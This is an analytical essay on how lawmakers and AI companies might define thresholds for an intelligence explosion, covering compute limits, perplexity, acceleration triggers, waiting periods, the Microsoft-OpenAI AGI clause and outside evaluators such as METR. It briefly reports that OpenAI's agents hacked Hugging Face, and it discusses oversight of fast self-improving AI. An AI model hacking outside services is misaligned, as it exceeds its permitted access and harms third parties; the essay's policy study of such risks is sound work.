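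A company's research staff can grow even while it rapidly automates its research. Automation may reduce the number of people it needs, but until AI can do every task, the people who do the remaining tasks may become more valuable, and the company may hire more of them.

As AI replaces people, more of the research budget should go to computing and less to salaries. But computing's share can also rise without any new automation. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, computing takes 75% of the total. Doubling the computing budget to train a larger model raises that to 86%. It would help to know how much of the computing goes to AI systems that do research inside the company, which is another of the 14 metrics.

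No single metric is reliable, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading several together. They would be seriously concerned, for example, if AI played a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more defects. They consider some figures too commercially sensitive to publish and suggest reporting these to governments confidentially. The metrics would suit an early warning or a duty to report, but they would be weak evidence in a criminal trial because many depend on how a company classifies its own work.

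### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its own work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure comes from a scale by Epoch AI, on which 26% of the work was at the level where AI "leads". Bodkin and colleagues define this level as AI completing most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. That is less independence than "only high-level supervision" might suggest. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

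OpenAI published its own report in September 2026. Bodkin and colleagues list what it measures, including how productive contributors are, how quickly they run experiments, how often agents succeed, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. The intervention rate is useful but ambiguous, because a person may step in after understanding the code and finding a mistake, or only because the program crashed. OpenAI's GPT-6 still could not complete some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

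### Why the shares can rise while progress barely changes

AI's share of code can rise without any change in what people produce. Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines of code a week, and AI then adds 400 lines of tests and charts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI's share rises from zero to 80%. The tests and charts may be worth having, but they have not made the research five times as fast.

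Even when AI replaces human work, the rest of a project may take as long as ever. A ten-week project might involve three weeks of programming, four weeks of waiting for experiments, and three weeks of choosing ideas and interpreting results. If AI instantly writes 80% of the code, programming falls to 0.6 weeks. If checking the AI's code takes half a week, the project takes 8.1 weeks, so the research is about 23% faster.

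The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any share of the work. The table assumes that AI does its share instantly and no better than people would, and that the rest takes as long as before:

| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

On these assumptions, the 26% of work that AI leads at Anthropic could make research at most about a third faster. The true limit is higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work and may have better ideas than people. But the table shows why the share of work that AI leads is a poor warning sign. The maximum speed of research only doubles as the share rises from 1% to 50%, but grows tenfold as it rises from 90% to 99%. These limits apply only to the labour, and a shortage of chips for experiments could cancel much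 of the speed-up.

Anyone who wants to use these figures as a trigger has to choose a value. Bodkin and colleagues reported in October 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a value at which its metrics would trigger limits, though some company policies set thresholds for the speed of progress instead. The choice may be urgent, because the share of Anthropic's work led by AI rose from about 1% in March to about 25% in August. That means the odds that AI led a given piece of work doubled roughly every month. If that continued, the share would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Two readings are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that a company could pass a threshold while a legislature was still debating it.

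Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require choosing a percentage. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could, work on that piece would stop until someone understood it. This would give "human approval" a meaning outsiders could check. It would not detect an intelligence explosion, though, because researchers might be able to explain every change to a system even if it was improving ten times as fast as before.

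## Computing power and speed of progress as triggers

The share of a company's research done by AI is hard to measure and open to dispute. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is much easier to establish, and lawmakers in Europe and America use it to decide which developers have safety duties. Other proposals use the speed of progress as the trigger, which is closer to what people fear about an intelligence explosion but harder to measure.

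### Counting operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it reads text in fragments called tokens. In a standard design, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

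A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer can check this estimate against its hardware. Running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would do about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. This model would be above the threshold in European law and below the American ones.

| | Threshold | Legal effect | Who can change the number |
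|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million per violation | The state legislature, with yearly advice from California's technology department from 2027 |
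| S.2938 (not law) | 10^26 | Developers must join a federal testing programme before they release the model. The fine is at least $1 million a day | The energy secretary, but only if Congress passes a joint resolution |

These duties are not aimed at an intelligence explosion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act require safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but do not require disclosures specific to automated AI research. In its view, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

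One advantage of the count is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the line, because it has already decided how many chips to use and for how long. The count also avoids a difficulty with criminal bans on superintelligence, which require people to imagine the finished machine. Two experts with the same company records should also arrive at nearly the same total.

In some cases, it is disputed which computing counts toward a threshold. Suppose a company uses a large model to write practice material and trains a smaller model on it. A recital to the European law counts the computing used to produce the practice material, while the bill in the U.S. Senate doesn't mention such material. The bill also defines "computing power" to include what a developer uses to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models, although its threshold is for training. A drafter could fix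 these problems in a paragraph, but couldn't make "most domains or tasks" precise so easily.

### How an explosion could stay below the line

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so a company's training runs don't have to grow. The company could train one model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then a much better one with the same number, and never reach 10^26.

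Better software also lowers the number of operations needed for a given result. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so a tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, or about 15 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations (the American threshold) in January 2027 would take 10^25 (the European threshold) in April 2028 and 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, in July 2029.

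| Assumption about training efficiency | Time until 10^26 operations become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Threefold gain a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 25 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 15 months |
| At least tenfold a year, which IFP considers possible | 12 months or less |
| The 19-month explosion in the example from Chan and colleagues | 11 months |

In the last case, after 17 months, the result that once took 10^26 operations takes 2 × 10^23, a fiftieth of the European threshold.

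The leading companies would still be regulated. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, which puts their developers well above all three thresholds. The more likely gaps are a second company that later reaches the same ability with fewer operations, and a successor model that a leading company trains from scratch with fewer operations. Under S.2938, a company might have to submit its old model for testing while a stronger one remained outside the programme.

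Training is also only part of the computing that would drive an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing than today's systems. The uncertainty is about tenfold in either direction. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this workforce would use 10^25 operations a day if the model had 500 billion parameters. None of that would normally count as training, unless the results became training data.

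Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is a first filter, not a definition of danger. It exempts thousands of small developers at almost no cost and leaves officials with a handful of models to examine properly. Under the European law, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line that does. This is a good defence of thresholds as triggers for safety duties, provided that someone does carry out the closer examination. It doesn't justify using them for early warning of an intelligence explosion, because the companies most likely to start one are already above the threshold, and their operation counts need not change when progress speeds up.

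The filter also becomes less accurate over time. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, objected to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes, he argued that a line a hundred times below the leading models would burden small developers and favour the large companies that can afford compliance. He has a point, since cheaper chips let more small companies cross any fixed line, which is a reason to raise it. But better software also lets them reach a given level of danger with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it, so no revision can account for both trends. To stay at the same level of ability, the threshold would have to halve every 4.5 months, far faster than Congress could pass joint resolutions.

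### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure takes better software into account. He wants it to inform shared safety standards and future efforts to pace development.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If better software lets a company reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a threshold based on perplexity still marks the same level of prediction, while one based on operation count does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers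 perplexity to computing power for this reason, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right measure.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a private collection of its own code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. A threshold separating these models would have to fall within that ten-point range, although the score is precise enough to make this possible.

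Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised two objections on 4 December. The first is that every company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 may mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a shared private test. His second objection is harder to meet. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it would miss later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and has been one of the main sources of progress since 2024. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

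### Company thresholds for acceleration

Leading AI companies have included thresholds for the speed of progress in their safety policies. They revise these policies often, but any such threshold has to specify what is progressing, what the normal pace is, and how long a faster pace must last. The best-known versions, from 2024 and 2025, differed greatly on these points.

| | What progresses | Normal pace | Period |
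|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 | Two years of progress in one year, observed or projected |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | One generation of models | Equivalent progress in 2024 | A fifth of the time, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | AI progress in general | Historical rates | Not specified |

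Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, was the most exact. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, the product of computing power and software efficiency, had grown about 35-fold a year, so meeting the threshold would take growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. Current growth is far lower. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, and efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows only about 20-fold. By this measure, progress has slowed since the years Anthropic used as its baseline.

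On Epoch AI's capabilities index, however, the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024. Someone who used that index and took the earlier pace as the baseline would conclude that AI now makes almost two years of progress every year. The same wording could therefore put Anthropic far below its threshold or almost at it, depending on the index and baseline.

IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A company and an outside evaluator could therefore disagree about whether a speed trigger had fired, even if both were honest.

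The words "observed or projected" also make a large difference to when the trigger is met. In the 19-month explosion, with the stock of chips fixed, software first completes a 1,000-fold gain within twelve months at about month 18, only weeks before the model breaks down. A forecaster who knew the curve could project the same gain in month 6, when progress was only about one and a half times as fast as at the start. Counting projected gains therefore gives a warning early enough to be useful, but it makes the trigger depend on a growth model whose main parameter nobody has measured well.

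OpenAI's version had a fixed baseline year and required the faster pace to last. Like the similar fivefold threshold discussed earlier, it might not take effect until month 18 of the example. Its unit, a generation of models, is weaker because companies choose when to finish a model and what to call it. OpenAI gave the step from its model o1 to its successor o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If it released smaller improvements more often, someone would have to judge whether four of them made up one generation. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by adding an alternative condition, an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, though that again requires a comparison with people.

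Google DeepMind's threshold applied to AI that had been used to make AI progress substantially faster than before. "Substantially" sets no specific level, and the company would also have to show how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from new chips or better human ideas. A cautious company could read the wording broadly and act early, but a regulator could not enforce it against a company that chose to read it narrowly.

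### Proposals to set the pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A day after publication, the letter had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

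The letter does not define "pace", which could mean a pause, a limit on monthly gains, or a rule that safety research must keep up. This vagueness does little harm here, because the signatories wanted the option to slow down and did not propose a rule for when to use it. Engineers can develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing before anyone decides what to forbid. But the signatories may disagree once someone has to choose a speed.

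IFP tries to define "pacing" precisely. It proposes an "if-then" scheme in which experts specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing into safety research, protection against AI's harms, or wider use of existing AI. Even under this form of pacing, AI could improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not think the evidence justifies such a shift yet, but it wants officials to prepare for one.

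The "then" is fairly clear, but the "if" is still missing. In a footnote IFP lists possible thresholds and says that they are illustrations, not proposals:

- AI models improve by more than a set amount over time on tests that are still difficult.
- An AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- An AI system designs and manufactures an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost.
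- Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, causes more than a set amount of harm.

Experts could probably agree on whether AI had broken a named form of encryption, but by then everything protected by that encryption would be at risk. A speed threshold could give earlier notice, but IFP's example leaves the period unclear because it refers to improvement both "over time" and "across model iterations". If the threshold applied to each new model, a company could stay under it by dividing one large improvement into ten small ones.

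Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, but they don't specify a measure or a number. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the best models gain about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. New records come every 53 days and add about two points each, so a limit of 1.2 points a month would forbid a typical record-setting model even if progress over the year were normal.

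Measurement error would also prevent an inspector from reliably telling whether a company had exceeded a monthly limit. The index's score for its leading model in September 2026 had a margin of error of about three points either way. If two models' errors are independent, the margin for the difference between them is about four and a half points, which is more than three months of ordinary progress. A yearly limit of 20 points would be easier to check, but a company could use it all in one week. A rule could combine a yearly limit with a separate limit on the size of each jump, though that limit would still have to be large enough to measure.

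### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up, but that progress would "still seem fast". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

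The limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the full passage, in which Amodei argues that people wrongly treat recursive self-improvement as something a company either does or does not do. He describes a range from AI that filters training data to AI that builds its own successor without human help or understanding, with the waiting period as a way to draw a line between them.

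The idea avoids several problems that made other triggers unworkable. An inspector does not have to measure AI's share of the research or decide whether an explosion has begun. The wait also sets a minimum generation time. A wait of at least 60 days for every generation allows at most six generations a year, which by Ord's result rules out singular growth. Progress could still be dangerously fast, because the rule does not restrict how much better each generation is than the last.

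All this depends on which models have to wait, which "significantly greater" does not specify. If an agency interpreted it as five points on Epoch AI's index, a company could use each new model immediately and never wait, because a typical new record adds only two points. If the agency chose one point, measurement error would often determine whether a model had to wait. The agency could keep the five-point threshold and close the loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, so that small gains added up. Amodei's wording does not specify which model to compare against.

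The phrase "enhance the capabilities" is also hard to interpret. Amodei's example of mundane work that AI has done for years is making arithmetic on Anthropic's chips more efficient. That work also frees computing power for training, so the phrase arguably bars a new model from doing it during the wait. A narrower reading would permit it, but a company might then describe much of its research as an efficiency project.

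Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment drops the word "significantly", so it covers any advance, however small. But it doesn't specify whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. If it is the industry's, a company in second place could improve its models freely until it caught up. It is also unclear when the 14 days start, because a company can keep improving the same model for months after the main training run, and each round might or might not restart the count.

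Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate how much delay the waiting periods would cause:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

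The delays are modest because the company continues its research during a wait, using its previous model, which is only somewhat worse. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If "significantly greater" exempted most of these improvements, the delay would be shorter. He describes the uncertainty as high, and the estimates come from the same kind of model whose weaknesses earlier sections described, but they are probably a better guide to the delay than the number of days in the rule.

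### Whether pacing is needed or workable

In September, David Sacks portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The companies do have an interest in rules that burden smaller rivals. That is a reason to examine who falls under a threshold, but it is not evidence about whether AI progress is about to accelerate. The flat trend on Epoch AI's index is better evidence for doubting an immediate need to act, but it offers little reassurance about the following year, because an intelligence explosion could be well under way before the index showed it.

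In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition pushes companies towards harm but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow the race. A precise trigger would leave a company less room to favour itself, because the company could not choose the measure or decide what "significantly" means.

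Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after the second he thought 85 was closer. If six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Defining how fast to approach that level is of little use to critics who believe that nobody can yet build such systems safely. They need a limit on ability, which brings back the difficulties of defining superintelligence.

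Competition is the main practical objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer to slow down but fear losing if they do so alone. Short pauses have happened anyway. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September, at what Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called "a real competitive cost". Countries have more room to slow down than companies do, but it is still limited. IFP estimates that America leads China by about eight months. A rule that delayed full automation by two months would fit within that lead, but the many years Lifland thinks safety requires would not. He therefore wants a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

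Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capability thresholds. Such a cap would again limit something countable, but it would apply to the activity that drives a software explosion, including the work of millions of AI researchers that a training threshold does not cover. It would be difficult to decide which computing counts as research. IFP notes that training and running a model produce different patterns of electricity use, so meters at a data centre might distinguish them if nobody tried to disguise the pattern. But a meter probably could not distinguish an AI system that designs the next model from one that answers customers' questions, because both involve running a model, not training one.

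## Leaving the decision to a regulator, panel or auditor

When nobody can measure whether a rule applies, the rule can define its terms by procedure, specifying who decides and on what evidence. An insurance policy, for example, might pay out if two doctors certify that the policyholder can no longer work. The insurer then does not have to define "can no longer work" for every illness and occupation. Microsoft and OpenAI once made billions of dollars depend on such a procedure, and the American and British bills use procedures to keep parts of their definitions up to date.

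### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains that under the original agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technologies if OpenAI developed AGI. The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new capabilities, but it left OpenAI's board to declare that AGI had arrived.

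OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. He quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

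The reported wording of the profit test refers to profits the systems could generate, so someone would still have to forecast prices, costs and competition. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since ordinary software could pass if enough people bought it. If rivals copied a highly intelligent system within weeks and drove down the price, that system could fail.

Neither company could judge neutrally whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI could declare AGI to leave the contract, or threaten to do so to negotiate a better deal. Microsoft stood to lose access to future technology, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* describes it as fighting hard to keep that access. OpenAI's leaders also preferred to leave such terms undefined. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would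 "define what that means" at that point.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that did not mention AGI:

| What was at stake | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
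| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The companies now rely on a fixed date instead of someone's judgment about whether AGI has arrived. A date works for dividing money because both sides can plan around it, but it would not work for a safety duty, which has to begin when AI becomes dangerous, whether that is before or after 2030.

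The panel did not remove the need for a definition either. In a joint statement two months before the change, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that "the contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, so the panel would have had a text to interpret. Under the announced terms, it would also have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the panel could not have acted if OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. A company facing a safety duty would have an incentive not to declare AGI, so a law that copied this procedure would have to let someone else refer a system to the panel.

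### Powers to revise a definition

The American and British bills delegate very different amounts of power. Under S.2938, the U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal testing programme, the energy secretary may propose a new definition of the systems the programme covers. The proposal could replace the compute threshold altogether, perhaps with a test of capability. But the new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Congress could make the same change without the secretary, so the secretary's power amounts to a right to draft a proposal. The bill sets no deadline for Congress to vote on it.

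This gives elected politicians full control and companies plenty of notice, but it is poorly suited to keeping up with AI. The secretary has 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan must include ways to adapt to more efficient algorithms, and Congress would still have to act on it.

ControlAI's May draft of the British bill would let a minister add to the list of precursor skills by regulation. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the addition but normally could not amend it, so the process can be much faster than passing an act. The minister could add only a skill that people could reasonably regard as a sign that a system is close to superintelligence. A company could ask a court to rule on whether a new skill qualifies.

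The same list determines which precautions developers must take, when the minister can issue an emergency order, and who commits a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. Being able to change the list quickly is valuable for the first two purposes but a problem for the third. If the minister added "long-term planning" in March, a team that had lawfully spent the winter improving its model's planning would have to stop or risk prosecution. Parliament could keep most of the speed by letting the minister extend the precautions but requiring a new act to extend the crime.

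The draft is even weaker on precursor accelerants, its term for prohibited research goals such as automated AI research. A numbering error attaches the requirement for Parliament's approval to a subsection that grants no power. Read literally, the draft would let the minister add an accelerant under the default procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House votes them down. A court would probably read the section as its drafters intended, but nobody should have to rely on that when the penalty could again be life imprisonment.

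### What an expert would consider meaningful

The British draft also delegates in a less obvious way. An improvement in a precursor skill is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The minister can prescribe tests and thresholds, but the results count only as evidence.

If the minister prescribes a hacking test and treats a gain of five points as a sign of material improvement, a court might still find that a gain of 4.9 points is material because an expert considers it meaningful. A company whose model gains 5.1 points could call an expert to say that the difference is within the test's margin of error. This makes it harder for companies to aim just below the limit, but they cannot be sure what the limit is until a court has heard the experts.

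The draft does not specify what happens when qualified people disagree. Nearly every improvement will be material if one expert who finds the gain meaningful is enough, and almost none will be if all experts must agree. A court would probably ask what a typical expert would think, much as it asks what a reasonable driver would do in a negligence case. But AI evaluators have no settled professional standard for a "meaningful" gain in hacking ability, so courts would have to develop one in the first few cases, and the burden would fall on those defendants.

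### Who sees the evidence

A decision-maker also needs evidence, and most of it is inside the companies. Anthropic has opened its records more than any other company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team's six members publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

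That exception kept important evidence out of the first published results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the central question for anyone watching for an intelligence explosion. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

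Redactions had mattered much less a few months before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The difference is probably due to the subject, since evidence about what speeds up AI research is valuable to competitors, and publishing it could speed up everyone's research. Anthropic's reason is therefore serious, but it leaves the public least able to check the evidence on the question that a speed threshold would depend on.

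For the pilot, each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That assessment covered only one month, but Anthropic has since committed to ongoing access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may extend outside review to more companies. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with external auditors or evaluators, which leaves open what they may publish and whether a company must act on their findings.

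None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, lets an evaluator force a company to stop by declaring that a threshold has been crossed. METR can publish its opinion, but it relies on others to act on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators have similar access, but they lack the supervisors' powers, which come from laws that a bank cannot cancel.

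Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties matter more because redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning against the evidence, so readers have to rely more on its judgment.

### Does a procedure only move the vagueness?

Regulators, panels and auditors still need to know what they are deciding. Suppose three experts must vote on whether a system is AGI. One relies on psychometric tests, another on freelance work, and the third on whether the system can match the best specialists in every field. A system with excellent test scores that fails half its freelance projects would get only the first expert's vote. If the second expert were replaced by another who trusts the tests, the system would win by two votes to one. Whoever appoints the panel therefore largely chooses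 the definition, and does so less openly than a legislature would.

METR's experience supports the objection. Its staff had expertise and unusually deep access, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Defenders of delegation can reply that societies already leave important, vague questions to institutions. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care. The US Federal Reserve must pursue "maximum employment", although no statute gives a figure. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only if qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from the evidence that it works. That standard is much like the British test for a material improvement.

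An institution can make vague words workable, but it needs many cases to do it. Judges compare each accident with earlier ones, and the Federal Reserve gets new employment figures every month, which can show that its last decision was a mistake. A panel that declares the arrival of superintelligence might make only one decision, with no precedent and no chance to learn from an error. Leaving the decision to an institution therefore works better for recurring questions, such as whether a new model is meaningfully better at hacking than the last. Evaluators could answer that for every major release and gradually build up examples for companies to consult.

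### When the transition takes months

Courts would be too slow for a transition that lasted months. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule on whether Google had broken the law until August 2024. Other institutions can move much faster. The Federal Reserve made two emergency interest-rate cuts within two weeks in March 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine that December, three weeks after the manufacturers applied.

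The vaccine decision was quick partly because the agency had settled the test beforehand. In June 2020 it told manufacturers that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and by December a trial with more than 40,000 participants had shown whether the vaccine met that threshold. A panel on AI could decide as quickly only if someone had already chosen the tests and collected baseline results. A procedure for making fast decisions therefore still needs a precise definition in advance, even if it is only provisional.

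Near the end of an intelligence explosion, even three weeks could be too long for a panel to reach a decision. In Chan and colleagues' example of a 19-month explosion, software quality doubles twice more in the three weeks after the tenfold point, so the panel would be ruling on a system that the company had already replaced. Ordinary reporting would fall behind earlier in the explosion. METR's pilot study covered the period up to mid-March 2026 and appeared about two months later, in May. With a two-month delay, a report on month 15 of the explosion would describe progress at five times the original pace when the true figure had passed ten.

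The British draft requires the minister to review the evidence behind the official precautions at least every six months. In the same example, progress would be at about 1.5 times its original pace at the month 6 review, nearly three times at month 12 and more than 20 times at month 18. Only the month 12 review would come when the acceleration was large enough to notice and there was still time to respond.

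The rules for what a company may do while it waits for a decision could matter more than how the decision-maker defines the threshold. A manufacturer generally cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so it loses sales during any delay and has a reason to supply good evidence. S.2938 similarly restricts the release of AI systems, but it lets a company keep training them and using them internally, which is how a software-driven explosion would happen. If a company may continue its research until a panel rules, it benefits from every request for more data because the request delays the ruling.

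The emergency order in the British draft reverses this, because the minister can stop the work first and examine it afterwards. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare such measures in advance, since an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The draft requires the minister to state the evidence for an order, but an unfair order could do a lot of harm in the six months before it needs renewing. If the minister stopped one company in month 12 of the example and left its rival alone, the rival's pace of progress could rise from nearly three times the original to more than 20 times before the order expired.
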